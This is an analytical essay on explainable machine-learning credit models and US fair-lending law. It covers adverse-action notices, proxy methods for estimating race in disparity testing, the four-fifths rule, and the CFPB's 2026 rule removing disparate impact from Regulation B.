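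The law settles part of the problem. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a notice explains why an applicant failed to qualify, so the comparison should be with someone close to the pass mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, though its published illustration used a more comfortably qualified profile. But Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in Regulation B on how to divide a joint effect among variables. So for some refusals by complex models, several lists of principal reasons may be equally defensible. This is a weaker objection than that the tools give false reasons, because many other lists would still be plainly wrong.

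People who use these tools often have no way to test the explanations. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Almost a quarter either had not checked whether their explanations matched the model or assumed that they did. Few of the 34 were using explanations to comply with regulations, so banks' compliance teams may be more careful.

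Human judgement of explanations is a poor substitute for testing them. Chen and Storchan cite a Microsoft Research study which found that people generally over-trust explanations of AI, whatever their expertise. An applicant who receives a notice never sees the model, so only the lender's staff are likely to catch a stated reason that is plausible but false, and they may be too trusting as well.

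### Keeping the model confidential

Lenders also worry that explanations will reveal too much about how they make decisions. Chen and Storchan point to the "5/24 rule" at Chase, their employer's consumer bank. As card users describe it, Chase refuses people who have opened five or more card accounts in the past 24 months. The public worked this out by comparing the bank's decisions on many applicants.

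In the example, outsiders reconstructed a lender's policy from its decisions, without an explanation tool, and the policy was a single numerical cut-off, which is easy to find. The research that Chen and Storchan cite on tools such as SHAP concerns people who can query a model repeatedly and see detailed output. A notice reveals far less, because it need only name a few factors, without numbers or cut-offs. Confidentiality is therefore a good reason not to publish SHAP values, but a weak reason to make a notice vague. The official interpretation does not let a lender leave out a principal reason, and "number of recently opened accounts" would be a true reason even if it helped people guess the rule.

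### Models that people can read

Another answer is to use models that need no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is closely associated with the view that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by construction. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, define these as models whose logic is explicit and small enough for a person to follow. They prefer such models where feasible, but accept that many modern systems, such as large language models, have no known interpretable version. That exception hardly applies to ordinary credit scoring, where lenders have used scorecards for decades.

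An interpretable model would remove some of these problems. If each factor has its own points, there are no joint effects to divide among factors. The lender would still have to choose a comparison group, and the model could still split points between two identical columns, though the lender's staff could see the duplication and remove it. FinRegLab reports an industry objection that a decision tree may count as interpretable yet have 50 or 100 layers, which nobody can follow.

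The main objection to simpler models is that they predict less accurately, which could mean more bad loans or more refusals of people who would have repaid. Advocates reply that well-designed interpretable models are just as accurate. Blattner and colleagues report relevant figures, though they did not set out to settle the question. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The logistic regression scored 0.820 and XGBoost 0.871.

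That gap of 0.051 probably overstates how much predictive performance is lost to interpretability, because XGBoost used 652 facts and the logistic regression used 44. The small neural network, which used the same 44 facts, scored only 0.802, so using a less readable model did not by itself improve the score. One company submitted a model designed to be more interpretable, which used 20 facts. The study does not identify that company's score, but the lowest of the six was 0.844, so the model scored at most 0.027 below XGBoost. Outsiders cannot check how readable that proprietary model is, and the data are more than a decade old. Still, these results suggest that the loss of predictive performance is modest. Even a modest loss can matter to a large lender, and FinRegLab called for more research on the trade-off.

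### Chen's position in 2018 and 2021

In 2018, Chen thought that recent work could explain complex models case by case, but in their 2021 paper, Chen and Storchan called the tools immature and brittle. They still described ECOA as giving customers a right to an explanation. Their main recommendation developed Chen's earlier hypothesis that different audiences need different explanations.

They do not go as far as Rudin. They advise firms to choose tools carefully but do not say what a lender should do if no tool can reliably find the reasons for its model's refusals. Chen's 2018 argument implies that such a lender has to use a different model.

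## How explanation relates to discrimination testing

A lender that knew the true reasons for every refusal would still not know whether its policy disadvantaged a group. Those reasons come from individual applicants' files, and detecting a group disadvantage requires comparing outcomes across many applicants and knowing which group each belongs to.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), which Chen wrote with Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao, Geoffry Svacha and Madeleine Udell, gives an example of how much explaining a lending decision can differ from testing for discrimination. In the example, a lender approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone with a low one. The people with high incomes all live in one neighbourhood, and those with low incomes all live in another.

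| Neighbourhood | Applicants from group a | Applicants from group b | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 30 | All approved |
| Low income | 30 | 70 | All refused |

A lender could send every refused applicant the same accurate notice, citing low income, and never consider race in any decision, yet still approve 70% of group a and 30% of group b. The gap wouldn't prove that the lender broke the law, since it might have a good business reason for its income rule.

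### The Apple Card investigation

Both questions came up in New York's investigation of the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs. In November 2019 customers complained that the bank had given women far lower credit limits than their husbands, even when the couples shared their finances. The state's Department of Financial Services reported in March 2021 that differences between the spouses' credit reports accounted for the different limits. It also analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no violation of fair-lending law, but it still called for the law to be strengthened.

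Chen and Storchan discuss the case in their 2021 paper on explanation tools. Different credit reports can explain why a husband and wife got different limits, but not why their reports differed. If a couple has always borrowed in the husband's name, the wife may have little credit history of her own, and a bank that relies on credit reports will pass that disadvantage on. Whether the law should allow this is a policy question that a better explanation of the wife's limit would not answer.

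### Stand-ins for race and age

In 2018 Chen argued that avoiding disparate impact restricts which facts a credit model can use, because some predictive facts are also proxies for a protected class. Chen's main example was the zip code, which correlates strongly with race. A model that uses it risks redlining, the denial of services to neighbourhoods where mostly racial minorities live. Chen also pointed to length of credit history, which correlates with age, so automated scoring may need to correct for it.

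The point about age is weaker. Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age itself, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A long credit history usually helps older applicants anyway.

Explanations can help lenders find stand-ins for race, since a lender that sees "zip code" among its reasons for refusal knows to check that variable. They help less when many facts each carry a little information about race and none ranks among the top four reasons. Popoola and Sheppard cite research by Fuster and colleagues finding that machine-learning credit scores were more accurate on average than traditional ones but had larger racial disparities. Popoola and Sheppard suggest that the richer data in such models may include stand-ins for race that nobody has removed.

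Applicants also differ in how much they can do with an explanation. Popoola and Sheppard describe work by Ustun and colleagues showing that people with lower incomes, less education and more debt face higher barriers to reversing a refusal. Two applicants may receive equally accurate notices, but only one may be able to act on theirs.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Measuring a racial gap requires data on race, which card issuers and car lenders mostly lack. They are not allowed to require applicants to state their race, though applicants can volunteer it for compliance checks. Chen raised this problem in October 2018, noting that researchers on algorithmic fairness did not seem to have discussed it. Three months later, Chen and four co-authors presented *Fairness Under Unawareness* at a conference in that field.

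The usual solution is a proxy model, which estimates race from facts the lender does have. The CFPB used one called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surname and address. It assumes that within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, and applies Bayes's rule to census data:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(address | race)

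Suppose two groups are equally large. A certain surname belongs to 2 in 1,000 members of group a and 1 in 1,000 members of group b, and 1 in 10,000 members of group a and 3 in 10,000 members of group b live in a certain area. Multiplying the two rates for each group gives a ratio of 2 to 3, so someone with that surname in that area has a 40% chance of belonging to group a and a 60% chance of belonging to group b.

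This method supported a $98 million fine against a large car lender. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that the method exaggerated racial gaps, and nobody had explained why.

### Thresholding and weighting

Chen and colleagues define the gap, or disparity, as

δ = μ(a) − μ(b)

where μ(a) is the approval rate of the advantaged group and μ(b) that of the disadvantaged group. They examined two ways of estimating it.

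The thresholded estimator assigns an applicant to a group if the proxy model's probability for that group is above a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and drops applicants who reach it for neither group. It then treats these assignments as correct. In the example above, anyone in the high-income neighbourhood has a 70% chance of belonging to group a. A 50% threshold therefore puts everyone there in group a, and everyone in the other neighbourhood in group b. The estimated approval rates are 100% and 0%, which gives a gap of 100 points instead of 40. The errors all widen the gap, because the misclassified members of group b are the ones the lender approved.

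The weighted estimator, which Chen and colleagues proposed, divides each applicant between the groups. For group u, the estimated approval rate is

μ̂(u) = Σ P(u | zᵢ) Yᵢ / Σ P(u | zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the information the proxy model uses about applicant i, and Yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved the applicant and 0 if not. (The paper's printed formula uses group a's probability for both groups, which must be a misprint because it would make every gap zero.) Each person in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b, so the 100 approvals there add 70 to group a's approvals and 30 to group b's. Each group's weights total 100 across both neighbourhoods, so the estimated approval rates are 70% and 30%, and the gap between them matches the true gap of 40 points.

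### When weighting fails

Weighting works in that example because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their race. It goes wrong when approval differs by race among people whom the proxy model cannot tell apart. In a large sample, the error in the estimated rate for group u is

−E[Cov(A = u, Y | Z)] / P(A = u)

The numerator is the average covariance between belonging to the group and getting approved, among people with the same proxy information. The denominator is the group's share of all applicants.

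In the paper's next example, the lender approves 70% of group a and 80% of group b in the high-income neighbourhood. In the other neighbourhood, it approves 20% of group a and 30% of group b. The last row of this table swaps those rates between the groups.

| Policy | True gap | Thresholded estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone decides | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Neighbours in group b do better | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
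| Neighbours in group a do better | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

The last row should worry a regulator most, because weighting understates the gap when a lender favours group a over otherwise similar neighbours in group b. The method is therefore too lenient in the cases where the lender may be treating people differently because of race.

A lender testing its own model could avoid this in principle. The model's decisions depend only on its inputs, so if the proxy model used all the same inputs, approval could not vary by race among people with the same proxy information. But the lender would need to know the racial make-up of people with each combination of income, debts and payment history, and census tables of surnames and addresses do not contain that.

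Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which applicants had reported their race. The public data omit surnames, so they inferred race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract and did not test the full surname-and-address method. Thresholding estimated the white approval rate about correctly but underestimated the Black and Hispanic rates, so it overstated the gaps. The error tended to be larger at higher thresholds. A high threshold counts only Black applicants in heavily Black tracts, and lenders approved them less often than Black applicants elsewhere.

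Weighting understated the gaps, which suggests that lenders approved white applicants more often than Black and Hispanic applicants in the same tract. That could reflect differences in income or debt as well as discrimination.

Kallus, Mao and Angela Zhou (2022) later proved, in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, that proxy data generally cannot determine the true gap, whichever estimator is used. They also worked out the range of gaps consistent with the data, which can be very wide. Under the policy in the table's second row, the lender would record 73 approvals out of 100 in one neighbourhood and 27 out of 100 in the other. Given only those figures and the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, the true gap could be anything from 14 points in group b's favour to 94 points in group a's.

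Sometimes a range is informative enough. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues paired the weighted estimator with a second one that errs in the opposite direction under conditions they could check on a sample with recorded race. They concluded that the US tax authority, which does not record race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. If a lender's true gap is a few points, a range of similar width might not show which group is worse off.

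### The four-fifths rule

Even an accurately measured gap does not establish unlawful disparate impact. Software for checking AI fairness often includes a "disparate impact" metric, which divides one group's approval rate by another's and treats 0.8 as the pass mark. That figure comes from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Chen argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) that the metric reduces the law to one of its parts and turns a rule of thumb for spotting possible problems into a standard of what is acceptable.

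Under the official interpretation of Regulation B in effect until July 2026, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. A ratio of approval rates does not measure the lender's needs or the alternatives, so passing or failing the four-fifths rule does not determine whether a policy is lawful.

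Estimating race makes the rule even less reliable. In the second row of the table, the true approval rates are 55% for group a and 45% for group b, a ratio of 0.82, which passes. The weighted estimate is 0.69 and the thresholded estimate is 0.37, so the lender would fail on both.

Chen had made a broader complaint in two papers co-written in 2021. In *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, Chen, Storchan and Eren Kurshan argued that inconsistent regulatory pressures, conflicting business goals and poor data create ethical risks that existing research does not adequately address. Kurshan, Chen, Storchan and Hongda Shen made a similar case about finance in *On the Current and Emerging Challenges of Developing Fair and Ethical AI...* They found that published ethical principles did not solve the practical problems of developers, who lacked suitable tools and organizational support. A good score on a fairness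 metric is therefore at most a starting point for a bank's compliance staff.

### The CFPB's 2026 rule

Chen noted in 2018 that it was uncertain whether ECOA covered disparate impact at all, and added in a footnote that the CFPB had signalled it might soon issue guidance limiting such claims. Almost eight years later, the CFPB went further than the footnote had suggested. It issued a binding rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which removed the "effects test", Regulation B's term for disparate impact, and stated that ECOA does not provide for it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

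The CFPB's argument is mainly about wording. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics and does not mention the effects of a lender's actions. The Federal Reserve added the effects test in 1977, relying on congressional reports, one of which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB now considers such reports too weak to outweigh the text. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" when it recognized disparate impact in employment law, shortly before Congress passed ECOA.

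The strongest precedent against the CFPB's view that ECOA does not cover disparate impact is a 2015 Supreme Court decision allowing such claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court held that the Act's section on property loans covers disparate impact even though, like ECOA, it has no wording about effects. The CFPB answers that neighbouring provisions of the housing law point to disparate impact and that ECOA has no similar provisions. The question remains open under ECOA because the Supreme Court has never ruled on it, and the few appeals courts that accepted or assumed such claims gave the text little analysis.

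Neutral criteria can still be unlawful under the new rule if a lender designs or applies them as proxies to intentionally help or harm a protected class. A lender that used zip codes to exclude Black applicants would still break the law, but one that used them only because they predicted default would not violate ECOA as the CFPB now reads it. Explanation tools can show that a model relied on zip code, but evidence of the lender's intention has to come from its emails, meeting notes and model documentation.

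Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other anti-discrimination laws.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reported that written arguments were scheduled through 12 January 2027. Two of the plaintiffs are fair-lending compliance firms, according to American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, so they have both expertise and a commercial interest in discrimination testing.

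The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit, in Massachusetts, on 29 October. Rouzer explains that they also object to a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and to new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

### Housing and state law

The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, so borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over home loans. The Act does not cover credit cards or ordinary car loans. Federal agencies no longer enforce disparate impact, so such claims depend on private plaintiffs and the states.

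State law can reach further than federal law. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025 (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*), but the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down. It argues that the rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

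These changes make Chen's work on missing data less relevant to federal law. Federal disparate-impact law now applies mainly to mortgages, where applicants' race is often on record and lenders have less need to estimate it. For credit cards and car loans, where race is usually missing, the estimators matter mainly under state law, though statistics on racial gaps may also help support a claim of intentional discrimination.

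### Which of Chen's arguments still apply

Chen's advice to avoid zip codes and other stand-ins for protected characteristics was based on disparate impact. ECOA now prohibits using such data only when a lender intentionally uses it as a stand-in, unless one of the lawsuits succeeds. Housing and state laws may still give lenders reason to follow the advice.

The 2026 rule also weakens Chen's argument that lenders must be able to check for discrimination when they choose whom to send card offers. It removes the effects test and provides that encouraging one group to apply cannot count as discouraging people outside the intended audience. Someone left off a mailing list therefore has little basis for a complaint under Regulation B without evidence of intentional discrimination.

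Chen's 2018 paper argues in its title that fair lending needs explainable models, and this argument depends on the notice duty. The CFPB's new rule does not amend that duty, which is in section 1002.9 of Regulation B, and it repeats that lenders must notify people they turn down for special credit programmes. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the lender would still have to tell each refused applicant that low income was the reason, whether or not ECOA applied to the 40-point gap. The rule also does not affect Chen's argument about finding errors in credit files, because that argument relies on accurate notices and the right to dispute mistakes under FCRA.
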